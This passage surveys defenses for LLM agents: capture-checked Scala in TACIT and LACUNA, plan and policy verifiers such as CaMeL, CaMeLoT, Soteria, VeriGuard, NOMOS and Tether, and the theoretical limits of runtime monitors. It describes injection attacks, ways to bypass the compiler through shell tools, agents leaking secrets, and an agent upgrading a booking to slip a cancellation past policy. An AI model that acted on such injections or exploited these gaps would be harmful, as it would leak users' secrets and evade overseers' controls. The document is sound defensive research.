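A runtime sandbox can stop a program halfway through, and it can't track data from a permitted read to a permitted request. A type checker can address both problems because it examines the whole program before it runs. In a typed programming language, every value has a type, which describes what the value is and what a program may do with it. For example, the number 7 has the type `Int`, and a name has the type `String`. The compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, checks that the types fit together. If a program divides a name by two, the compiler reports an error and doesn't produce a runnable program.

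Ordinary types don't show whether a function uses files or the network. A function that counts the words in a document can have the same type as one that also emails the document to a stranger. Odersky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL use Scala 3 with an experimental feature called capture checking, which lets types distinguish the two functions. Their system is called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types).

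### From the model's text to a running program

TACIT connects to an existing harness as an MCP server. The model does not call one tool to read a file and another to send a request. It writes a short Scala program that combines the steps, and TACIT handles the program in this order:

1. The compiler checks the whole program, including its use of files, commands and the network.
2. If the check fails, TACIT returns the compiler's error messages to the model, which can correct the program. Nothing has run yet.
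3. If the check succeeds, TACIT runs the program in a local Scala session and returns the output. Later programs can use values from earlier ones, and the compiler checks each new program against them.

A program that the compiler accepts can reach the outside world only through TACIT's library of functions. The model can get around this limit if it also has access to the harness's own shell and file tools, which bypass the compiler, so the project's GitHub page, lampepfl's *TACIT*, advises users to turn those tools off.

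Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud model, the code it writes and the material it reads may all be hostile. They trust the compiler, the library, the software that runs accepted programs, and a separate model that handles confidential text and usually runs on the user's own machine.

### Capabilities and capture sets

A capability is a program value, such as an open file or permission to contact certain hosts, that code must hold to use a resource. Code cannot invent a capability and has to receive it from other code. Older languages such as E and Joe-E also controlled access this way, but they relied on checks at run time. Before the program runs, Scala's compiler determines which capabilities each value could hold.

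The compiler records them in the value's type as a capture set. A logger that writes to a file called `out` has the type `Logger^{out}`, where the caret introduces the set and the braces enclose its members. The set is an upper limit, so it includes every capability the value might use, even one it never uses in practice. Functions have capture sets too:

| Type | Function it describes |
|---|---|
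| `String -> Int` | Takes text, returns a whole number and holds no capabilities |
| `String ->{out} Int` | Takes text, returns a whole number and may use `out` |
| `String => Int` | Takes text, returns a whole number and may use any capability |

A function with an empty capture set is pure. It can calculate a result from its input, but it can't write to a file, send a request or print anything.

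The compiler compares capture sets whenever a program passes a function to other code. If the function has capture set C and the other code accepts only functions limited to D, the compiler requires C ⊆ D, meaning that D must cover every capability in C. If the other code accepts only pure functions, D is empty, so C must be empty too.

Capabilities in TACIT also expire. To work with files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with a folder name and a block of code. The library creates a capability for that folder, passes it to the block and withdraws it when the block ends. A program might try to keep its access by returning a function that reads another file later. That function's capture set would have to include the folder's capability, which has no meaning outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program.

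An agent can break this rule without obvious bad intent. In one test run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from the block. Each handle holds the folder's capability, so the compiler rejected the code. A program that needs only the file names could return those, because a name is plain text.

### A contract in a sealed container

The library uses a container type called `Classified` for secrets. An operator lists the protected paths, and the library returns the contents of any file there inside this container. Suppose an agent is working with a confidential contract, inside a block that gives it access to the project folder. The compiler accepts this program:

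```scala
val contract: Classified[String] = readClassified("secrets/contract.txt")
val size: Classified[Int] = contract.map(text => text.length)
```

Its parts have the following meanings:

- `val` gives a name to a value. The value's type follows the colon, and the value itself follows the equals sign.
- `Classified[String]` is a sealed container with text inside. The square brackets hold the type of the contents.
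- `readClassified` reads the protected file named in parentheses.
- `text => text.length` is a function. `text` stands for the input, and `text.length` is the number of characters in it. The arrow here only separates input from result, whereas in a type it would mean that the function may use any capability.
- `map` applies the function to the contents of the container and puts the result in a new container.

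The program calculates the contract's length, but the answer is sealed too. Now suppose `out` is an ordinary file that the agent may write to, and the agent adds this line:

```scala
contract.map(text => out.write(text))
```

The instruction `out.write(text)` would copy the contract into the unprotected file. The library defines `map` so that it takes a function of type `T -> U`, where T is the type of the contents and U is the type of the result. T is `String` here, and U is `Unit`, Scala's type for an operation that returns nothing useful. The compiler therefore compares two types:

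| | Type | Capture set |
|---|---|---|
| Function that `map` requires | `String -> Unit` | Empty |
| Function that the agent wrote | `String ->{out} Unit` | {`out`} |

The second set contains a capability and the first allows none, so the compiler rejects the program. The agent had permission to read the contract and to write to `out`, but the compiler refused to let data move from one to the other. Printing inside `map` also fails, because printing needs a capability too. One agent in the experiments tried to print a GitHub key this way.

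The same rule prevents the less obvious leak described earlier, in which a program's choice of request reveals whether the contract's price exceeds a million dollars. A pure function can compare the price with a million, but the result is a `Classified[Boolean]`, a sealed true or false. Code outside the container can't use a sealed value to choose between two requests, and code inside `map` can't send requests.

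If the agent prints a `Classified` value from outside `map`, the cloud model receives only the word "Classified" and some asterisks. TACIT writes the real contents to a separate output that only the user can read. To summarize a contract, the agent's program passes the contract's `Classified` container to the trusted model, which returns its summary in another container. The cloud model can therefore plan the work without seeing the contract, and the user can read the summary. A hidden instruction in the contract might still distort the summary, but the trusted model has no tools to act on it.

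`Classified` keeps secrets from leaking but does little to keep out bad data. According to a more recent description of the software, Glama's *TACIT*, an agent can seal any text and write it over a protected file unless the operator turns such writes off. The newer version can also send sealed data to an approved host, for example to log in to a service with a key that the agent can't read. The secret's safety then depends on which hosts the operator approved. If the operator supplies no list, only the agent's own program limits the hosts, so leaving this setting empty would be a serious misconfiguration.

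### Three requirements and a restricted language

Odersky and colleagues state three properties that the agent's language must have:

- **Capability safety.** A program cannot forge a capability or hide its need for one. Without this property, an agent could make its own permission to open a `Classified` container.
- **Capability completeness.** Every operation that matters for safety requires a capability, except for those that the runtime can contain by other means. A function that contacted the network without one would be an unguarded exit.
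- **Local purity.** The language can require that a particular part of a program use only certain capabilities, or none. `map` depends on this property.

Full Scala does not meet these requirements. A type cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type, which might omit a capability. Reflection, which finds and calls code by name at runtime, bypasses the compiler's check. The Scala reference page *Safe Mode* acknowledges that programmers sometimes need such features but advises against offering them to agents.

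Safe mode is a restricted version of Scala for untrusted code. It forbids unchecked casts and pattern matches, a module of deliberately unsafe functions, annotations that silence the compiler's warnings, and reflection. It turns on capture checking and makes the compiler track values that might be missing. It also lets programs call a global function only if that function is safe. A library's author can vouch for code that breaks these rules internally, such as a cache, but a mistake there could undermine the guarantee for every agent that uses the library.

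A program could leak part of a secret in an error message. No compiler can rule out every failure, because a machine may run out of memory, so TACIT catches the error while the program is running and turns it into an ordinary value, which it can seal like any other.

An early version of TACIT enforced the restricted language by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns, as lampepfl acknowledges. Such a search can miss constructions its author didn't anticipate, as the command denylists described earlier did. The later version can also use the compiler's safe mode, which is still experimental but which Glama lists as on by default.

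The guarantee also depends on the compiler. The basic type system behind capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs a proof of its own. Even with that proof, the compiler that implements the type system could have a bug. The reusable part of TACIT's library is about 1,000 lines long, so a person can review it, but the Scala compiler and the software that runs its output are far larger. The type checker also can't control a program that the agent's code starts, such as a test runner.

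### Tests with planted secrets

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, some of which required work on the secrets, such as summarizing a confidential incident report. They combined each task with each of 10 injection attacks, which ranged from an instruction in a code comment to a fake error message asking for credentials, for a total of 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker, who asked for secrets directly in 5 and used a false pretext, such as an emergency password change, in 6.

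Two models went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with the secrets as ordinary text. The researchers counted a leak whenever a secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Trials | Leaks with `Classified` | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
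| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

The typed version had no leaks, as its design predicts, so these trials mainly test whether the implementation works. The comparison with the untyped version is weaker evidence. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without types, and the difference between its two leaks in 131 untyped trials and the typed version's zero could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 13 leaks came from the same 11 malicious requests. These results show that MiniMax readily complies with such requests, but 11 tasks written by TACIT's own designers can't establish how often agents leak secrets in practice.

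The experiment also doesn't compare types with a sandbox, because the untyped version let the agent read and print the secrets freely. A sandbox that made the secrets folder unreadable would presumably have stopped these leaks too, but the agent then couldn't have summarized the incident report, which is where types have an advantage. With `Classified`, Sonnet completed 99.2 percent of the 120 legitimate trials correctly, compared with 83.3 percent without it. MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with it and 88.3 percent without. Odersky and colleagues don't credit the types with Sonnet's improvement. They suspect their setup caused the difference, since Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

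They also adapted AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. It covers banking, office work, the messaging service Slack and travel. Across two models and 1,926 injection trials, the benchmark counted one successful attack. The user had asked for one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel's name as a success. The policy allowed the agent to show public reviews, so the type checker did not reject the code.

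These trials didn't include an unprotected agent for comparison, so we can't tell from them how many attacks TACIT itself prevented. They also measured how many tasks the agents could still complete. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's success rates as comparable to those of CaMeL, a system covered in the next section, but the results vary widely. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT's agent completed 64.3 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 1.4 percent for CaMeL. With o4-mini-high, it completed 52.9 percent of the office tasks, compared with 81.4 percent for CaMeL.

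### Ordinary work under the type checker

A safe agent that can't do its job is of little use, so Odersky and colleagues also compared TACIT with normal tool calls on tasks without attacks. The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customers who want to change a flight or return an order. The researchers ran each task 10 times:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
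|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

TACIT did slightly better in all six comparisons. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to clearly structured data and to the compiler's error messages. But only the TACIT agents could combine several steps in one program, so some of the gain may come from writing code of any kind.

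The second benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, contains 300 real software problems from GitHub. MiniMax M2.5 solved 43.3 percent with normal tools and 41.7 percent with TACIT, a difference of five problems. The researchers suggest that fixing software relies on shell habits that are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

Once warmed up, the compiler checked a typical program in under a second. On τ²-bench, between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and the type of task, and those programs needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. The worst case was DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks, which needed only about 11 retries per 100 programs.

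Many of these errors were unrelated to security. For example, agents forgot that a reservation might be missing, or wrote a dollar sign in a way that Scala parses as the start of a variable name. The compiler can also reject a harmless program because of an inaccurate type. In one case, an agent wrote a function to print the first few lines of a file but declared that the file handle held no capabilities. The agent could fix such an error by correcting the declaration, without changing what the function did.

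### Accepting or rejecting a whole action

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same language to build agents in a different way. Odersky and four of the paper's authors also worked on TACIT. In LACUNA, a developer writes an ordinary Scala program and leaves gaps for a model to fill while the program runs. Each gap has the form `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a request in plain English and `T` is the type of result the program needs.

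When the program reaches a gap, the model receives the request, the required type and the surrounding source code. It writes Scala code for the gap, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had typed it there. If the code passes, it runs immediately. If it fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The model's code can contain further gaps, so an agent can divide a large task into smaller ones that are each checked separately.

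Zhao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an account balance of 100. The program asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as an `Int`. The first line of the model's code would subtract 50, but the second would return a sentence about the remaining balance instead of an integer. The compiler finds the mismatch before the first line runs, so the balance stays at 100.

If a system had run the code line by line, the subtraction would have taken effect before the error appeared. Running a corrected version from the top would then subtract 50 a second time:

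| Event | Balance with line-by-line execution | Balance with LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 100 | 100 |
| After the faulty code | 50 | 100 |
| After the corrected code | 0 | 50 |

This all-or-nothing behavior covers only errors that a compiler can find. Accepted code may still stop halfway because a server is down or a disk is full, leaving the agent to deal with the unfinished work. Accepted code can also be wrong. For example, a program that subtracted 60 and returned a whole number would pass the check.

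Capture checking is optional in LACUNA. When a developer turns it on, the model's code can use only the capabilities available at its gap. The developer can provide a file for one step and a network connection for another, so neither step's code has both. Zhao and colleagues also let the trusted local model fill a gap inside `map`. The local model can then write code after seeing the secret, but the compiler still requires that code to be pure.

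These limits are only as tight as the developer makes them. In LACUNA's version of AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded, 7 of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues explain that the compiler can't stop an attacker from steering the model into misusing a capability the task needs.

### Do models know enough Scala?

Language models have seen far less Scala than Python, and very little Scala with capture checking, so they may struggle to write it. Odersky and colleagues argue that the extra notation is light and repetitive, so a model can learn it from instructions and a few examples. TACIT's low retry rates support this argument for short programs that mostly call functions from a prepared library.

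LACUNA's results are more mixed. Zhao and colleagues first tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, 830 hard research questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The best of three inexpensive models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered 27.1 percent correctly. The compiler rejected 8.6 percent of the model's code, which led to an average of 0.7 retries per question, though about two-thirds of the questions needed none. The researchers conclude that the checks did not reduce accuracy, but they did not run the same agent without them, so this benchmark can't confirm that conclusion.

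On τ²-bench, they did include an agent with normal tool calls. The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 392 tasks were:

| Type of task | Tool calls | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Telecom with a set workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| All tasks | 90.0% | 76.0% |

LACUNA solved about 55 fewer tasks than the normal agent, a result Zhao and colleagues call "on par" overall. Retail was the worst case, with 22.4 percent of the code rejected and 7.1 retries per task. They explain that code for a conversation is harder to write because it has to combine tool results, earlier messages and the company's rules.

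The compiler rejected 3.2 percent of the retail code written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, and 89 percent of its code for telecom tasks. The model solved 14.9 percent of the telecom tasks this way and 15.8 percent using normal tool calls, so it did poorly with either method.

Unfamiliarity with Scala probably explains part of LACUNA's shortfall, as its designers suspect. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because an older DeepSeek model wrote Scala for TACIT on the same kind of retail tasks without losing accuracy. LACUNA is harder to use, since the model has to write part of the agent's control flow as well as its tool calls. The two studies also used different settings, and LACUNA's models ran each task only once, with reasoning turned off. Testing one model on both systems and on a Python version without type checks would separate these effects.

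Even with better models, this approach would still depend on one unusual language. Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types, but Scala's documentation describes capture checking, the feature that does this, as "still highly experimental and unstable". Haskell can already separate pure functions from the rest, but a developer would have to build the capabilities. A new language designed for agents would start with no human-written examples for models to learn from. A team whose agent is written in Python can still use TACIT, because only the model's snippets have to be in Scala. LACUNA requires the surrounding program to be in Scala too.

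## How can a plan or policy be verified before tools are called?

Type checking suits agents that write code in a particular language. Many agents act through tool calls instead, and many of their rules concern order, such as asking the user before sending a message. A verifier can check the agent's plan, the proposed set of tool calls for one task, against such rules and reject it before the first call. It can also check the policy that will be applied to the agent's calls. Verifying a policy shows that its rules have certain properties, not what the agent will do, so the system still has to apply the rules to each call at runtime.

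### From tracking data to checking a plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes an agent write its plan as a program. A privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material, such as emails, and returns a structured value, such as an address. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its origin and permitted readers. At each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

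An instruction hidden in an email can't change the plan, because the privileged model never reads the email. It can still change a value the plan uses, such as an address, but the label marks that value as untrusted, and the policy can block anything sent to that address. This protection makes agents less useful: *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites drops in task success of 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

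CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so a refusal can still leave a task half finished. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check between writing the plan and running it:

1. CaMeLoT parses the plan and extracts its tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It turns these into a finite-state system, a map of every position the plan can be in and every step between positions. Each state carries true-or-false facts, such as whether the plan has called a certain tool or whether an argument came from an untrusted source.
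3. A model checker, a program called nuXmv, tests each rule against every path through the system.
4. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a counterexample, which is a path that breaks the rule. CaMeLoT describes this path to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan. The check repeats until the plan passes or the model runs out of attempts.

CaMeL then runs the accepted plan with its usual runtime checks.

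### A rule about email, tested on four steps

Suppose an agent must not send an email after reading confidential data unless the user approves. A user asks it to summarize a confidential contract for a client, and the agent writes this plan:

1. Read the contract.
2. Summarize it.
3. If the summary is longer than a page, ask the user for approval.
4. Email the summary to the client.

Assume that the approval tool ends the plan if the user says no. The rule needs three facts: `confidential` becomes true once the plan has read confidential data, `approved` becomes true once the user has approved, and `email` is true while the plan is sending an email. CaMeLoT uses computation tree logic (CTL), a notation for statements about a system's possible futures. In CTL, the rule is:

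AG((email ∧ confidential) → approved)

A means "on every path", and G means "in every state along the path". The rest requires that whenever the plan sends an email after reading confidential data, the user has already approved. The plan has two paths:

| Step | Facts that are true if the summary is long | Facts that are true if the summary is short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | confidential | confidential |
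| 2. Summarize | confidential | confidential |
| 3. Ask | confidential, approved | Step skipped |
| 4. Email | confidential, approved, email | confidential, email |
| Result | Rule holds | Rule fails at step 4 |

The right-hand path is the counterexample, and the check found it before the agent had opened the contract. The model repairs the plan by removing the condition from step 3, so that the agent always asks. The new plan has a single path, and `approved` is true when the agent reaches the email, so the rule holds.

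CaMeLoT ignores branch conditions and treats every branch as possible, so it can reject a safe plan. Suppose the agent asked for approval and sent the email only when the summary was long. No actual run could send an email without approval, but the checker would still include a path that skips approval (step 3) and sends the email (step 4). CaMeLoT also treats a value as untrusted if it can't determine the value's origin in advance.

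Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six need information that exists only at runtime, such as who can open a shared file. The results imply that CaMeLoT's early checks blocked about as many of the 97 harmless tasks (24) as CaMeL's runtime checks did (26). The researchers mostly turned off plan repair, which might recover some of the tasks that CaMeLoT blocked.

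A second experiment used a plan for investigating a security alert and seven unsafe variants, each written to break one rule. CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and caught all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. In one variant, the agent never disconnected the infected computer. No individual call was wrong, so checking calls one at a time would have missed the problem. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of these rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce a wider range of rules, not how often it would catch unsafe plans in general. They argue that checking a plan takes far fewer resources than running it, but their evaluation includes no timings.

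### Soteria's three checks

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that also takes branch conditions into account. One example is a plan for canceling a flight. The agent looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. Otherwise, the agent declines. Soteria uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check three properties of such plans.

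Every call must satisfy its tool's precondition. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount. The verifier works out what must be true at each step from earlier branch conditions and each tool's guarantees about its results.

The plan must also be able to make progress from every state. The two branches in the example cover every possible age of the booking. If the plan declined only after 48 hours, a booking made 30 hours ago would leave the agent with no next step, and Soteria would reject the plan.

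Finally, every path must comply with the policy. The airline requires the agent to confirm, before canceling a trip, that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. The example plan omits this step, so it fails this check.

The planning model receives the errors and can retry up to eight times. It can also reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans in one test passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no version passes completely, Soteria proceeds with the best one and relies on a runtime monitor, which checks every call against the same rules.

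He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from τ²-bench and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. They compared it with an unprotected agent, a system in which a language model judges each call, and two rule-based monitors. A run counted as successful if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | Best baseline for each model | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
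| 50 airline tasks | 30.0–56.0% | 60.0–88.0% |
| 114 retail tasks | 20.2–46.5% | 35.1–90.4% |
| 43 Toolathlon tasks | 2.3–11.6% | 9.3–18.6% |

Soteria's agents broke no rules, but the researchers scored the runs with the same rules the monitor enforces, so the result mostly confirms that the monitor works. On the airline tasks, the plan check alone reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another, and the monitor stopped the rest. The agent treats the verified plan as guidance and may depart from it, although Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only planned steps. In CaMeLoT, the interpreter runs the same program that the checker accepted.

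The plan seems to help more with finishing the task. Without protection, Claude Opus 4.6 made the required change in only 57 percent of the retail tasks that needed one, and often transferred the customer to a person instead. With Soteria's plans, it always made a change when one was required. The advantage is less certain for weaker models. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria succeeded in 50.8 percent of tasks and the best baseline in 48.0 percent, a difference too small to show which is better. Soteria's protection also prevented some useful work on Toolathlon, where Opus completed 30.2 percent of tasks without it, ignoring violations, and 18.6 percent with it.

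In measurements by He and colleagues, planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, depending on the model, and the 99th percentile was as high as 8 seconds. These times cover the whole planning stage, so verification alone takes less.

### Policies checked in advance and applied at runtime

A policy can serve many tasks, so a slow proof is acceptable. In VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) developed at Google, a language model turns a written security request into a Python function that checks the agent's actions. The model also writes a contract specifying what must be true before and after the function runs. VeriGuard prompts the user to clarify ambiguities, tests the function and then uses a verifier called Nagini to prove that the function meets the contract.

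At runtime, a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data, and the function then allows or blocks the action. The proof doesn't cover the extraction, so if the model misreads a recipient's address, even a correct function will check the wrong address.

NOMOS checks a policy without formal proofs. A language model translates a company's written policy into rules built from a fixed set of conditions, and it does this five times. Ordinary code then compares every proposed rule with the list of tools to find rules that can't work. Yu and colleagues found such defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. One rule required authentication before any action, which blocked the tools that authenticate customers. After these checks, which take milliseconds, NOMOS keeps the rules that most of the translations agree on. At runtime, it checks each tool call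 in microseconds, using only facts from tool results and the user's own messages.

The two studies measured different kinds of harm:

| System and tasks | Harm without the system | Harm with it | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard, Agent Security Bench, four models | 49.9–63.7% of attacks succeeded | 0% | 57.1–85.1% of tasks completed under attack |
| NOMOS, τ²-bench airline | 66.3% of state-changing calls broke a rule | 2.6% | Task success improved |
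| NOMOS, τ²-bench retail | 30.8% of state-changing calls broke a rule | 6.9% | Task success roughly preserved |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | 46.5% of attacks succeeded | 0% | Success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% |

VeriGuard's formal proof may have contributed little to stopping attacks. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, although the agents it checked completed only 40.2 to 68.3 percent of their tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof.

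NOMOS can make harmless tasks fail when they require the agent to act on something it discovers. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one repaired rule reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but success on harmless tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. The rule blocks targets that the user didn't name, and many of these tasks involve contacting people whose names appear only in the messages.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of a policy in advance and evaluates each shell command by what it does when it runs, because the command's text is a poor guide to its effects. The policy's author writes it in Lean 4, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. A proof might show, for example, that an agent can't use the network after reading a sensitive file in a run of any length. Tether then runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system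 and holds its network requests. It infers the command's effects from its system calls and keeps or discards those effects according to the policy.

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and uploads it again. Copying the inventory transfers its label to the report, so Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, although the two commands are identical. The proof assumes that Tether has inferred the right effects. Sistla and colleagues tested this assumption with automatically generated sequences of file operations.

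The Tether evaluation tested one policy on two coding benchmarks, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless runs in total. Tether stopped 100 percent of the attacks it could trace and refused 2.3 percent of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0 percent on the other. These rates exclude runs that used databases or background services it couldn't follow, as well as attacks that broke no rule about data or access, so the 100 percent figure doesn't apply to all attacks.

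### When the plan depends on what the agent finds

Branches let a verifier check a plan before the agent knows which steps it will take. Soteria can verify the cancellation plan without knowing the booking's age, because the plan covers both possibilities. But the planner has to anticipate the relevant outcomes, and an agent fixing a program may not know its next step until it has seen the latest test results. Soteria also rejects plans with loops, so it couldn't accept "edit the code and rerun the tests until they pass".

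The agent can instead plan one segment, have it checked, run it and then plan the next. Soteria does something similar in the airline and retail tests, where it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Its success rates show that replanning can work, but it is expensive. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost $0.125 in model fees, compared with $0.031 for the unprotected agent.

The email rule shows what a checker must carry from one segment to the next. Suppose the first segment reads and summarizes the contract. It contains no email, so it passes. After seeing the summary, the agent proposes a second segment that emails it to the client:

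| What the checker remembers | `confidential` | `approved` | Result for the second segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False | False | Accepted |
| Facts from the first segment | True | False | Rejected until the agent adds an approval step |

Even with this memory, the checker can't determine whether the work can be finished within the rules. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security agent that may investigate an alert for a long time before it has to disconnect a computer, which requires approval. Checking the whole plan at the start would reveal a missing approval step. A segmented check would reveal it only when the agent planned the disconnection, after it had already done the investigation and perhaps changed other systems.

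Rules about future actions also become harder to check. For example, if the agent must close every ticket it opens, one segment may open a ticket that a later segment closes. The checker has to record the open ticket and check again when the task ends.

Replanning can also reintroduce prompt injection. CaMeL's planner never reads untrusted material, but a planner that reads an email before writing the next segment may follow instructions in the email. The checker still rejects any segment that breaks a rule, but the attacker can steer the agent toward any plan the rules allow. Neither He and colleagues nor Nikolaou and colleagues compared segmented and whole-plan checking on the same tasks, so the size of these losses is unknown.

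### Errors in the specification

People and language models usually work together to write the specification, which is the set of formal rules that a plan or policy must satisfy. For Soteria, a model drafted the rules and the researchers corrected them, which took a few hours per benchmark. They still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results. VeriGuard relies on the user to confirm that the model's contract expresses what they wanted. In NOMOS, a person prepares the set of possible conditions before the model writes the rules. Tether's author writes the rules, labels the sensitive files and chooses the properties to prove.

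CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request. The model fills in a fixed form, and ordinary code translates it into CTL. This method identified exactly the right state-changing tools for 85 of 97 test tasks. When models wrote the formulas directly, the weakest model produced a fully usable set for 12 tasks, mostly because it invented names. Software can detect invented names, but a valid formula with the wrong meaning is harder to detect. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

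The email rule contains an error of this kind. Once the user approves, `approved` stays true for the rest of the plan. An agent could therefore ask for approval first, then read the contract and send five emails about it. The model checker would accept this plan because it satisfies the formula, although the user had nothing to review when giving approval. The rule's author could fix this by resetting `approved` to false whenever the agent reads confidential data and after it sends an email. NOMOS similarly requires a new confirmation after each attempted change.

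In the airline tests, the policy allows cancellation of business-class bookings, and an unprotected agent upgraded a customer to business class in order to cancel. He et al. say the policy doesn't permit this workaround, but their formula for the rule requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and then canceled it would apparently satisfy the formula.

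A proof can't reveal such an error if the function and its contract share the same misunderstanding, which is a risk when one model writes both. Testing the policy on past behavior can help. In one NOMOS trial, the instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed the structural checks, but when Yu and colleagues tested it on recorded runs of an unprotected agent, they found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

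This replay finds rules that refuse too much, but it misses rules that permit too much, because those cause no refusals in the replayed runs. To find them, the author needs examples that the rules should reject, such as the plan that asks for approval before reading the contract.

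## Which checks must stay at runtime?

Even a correct policy can fail if the system checks it at the wrong time. A runtime monitor records what a program has done so far, but not what it would have done with different data. A static checker can cover every possible run, but it must accept or reject the program before the user has typed inputs such as a file name. Computer scientists worked out the limits of both approaches long before AI agents existed.

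### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Because the monitor decides from the steps so far in a single run, it can enforce a rule only under three conditions:

- The rule judges each run separately, without comparing it to other runs.
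- Once the steps so far break the rule, no later step can put it right. The program might stop before that step, so the monitor can't wait for it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there is never a moment to intervene.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that a specified bad thing never happens. "Never write outside the project folder" is a safety property. "Close every ticket eventually" isn't, because the program could still close a ticket that has been open for a year. A one-hour deadline would make it a safety property, because the monitor could then detect when the program breaks the rule.

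A monitor can also remember earlier steps. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which needs a memory of only two states:

| State | Program reads a file | Program sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | Allow, and switch to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

Information flow is harder. Consider two programs that work with a confidential contract:

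```text
Program A:
    price = read the contract
    if price > 1,000,000: request template 1
    otherwise:            request template 2

Program B:
    price = read the contract
    request template 1
```

Program A leaks through its choice of request, as in the earlier contract example. Program B reveals nothing, because it makes the same request at any price. If the price is 1.2 million, both programs read the contract and request template 1, so a monitor that observes only these steps must treat them alike. It can either let program A leak or block program B unnecessarily. The difference would appear only in another run, such as one with a price of 800,000.

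Schneider concludes that monitors of this kind cannot enforce exactly this policy. They can only enforce a stricter one, such as the rule against sending anything after reading a file, and that rule also blocks program B.

Schneider also shows that when several monitors watch the same program, it has to obey all their rules. This holds only for steps that each monitor can observe. In the conflict between a guard and a sandbox described earlier, the harness sent the report from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's network rule never applied to it.

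### Rules that a static checker can decide

A static checker can compare the two branches of program A and find that the request depends on the price. But no checker can give the right answer for every program. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program ever deletes the file `results.csv`. Take a program p that never touches this file, and give the checker the following:

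```text
run p
delete results.csv
```

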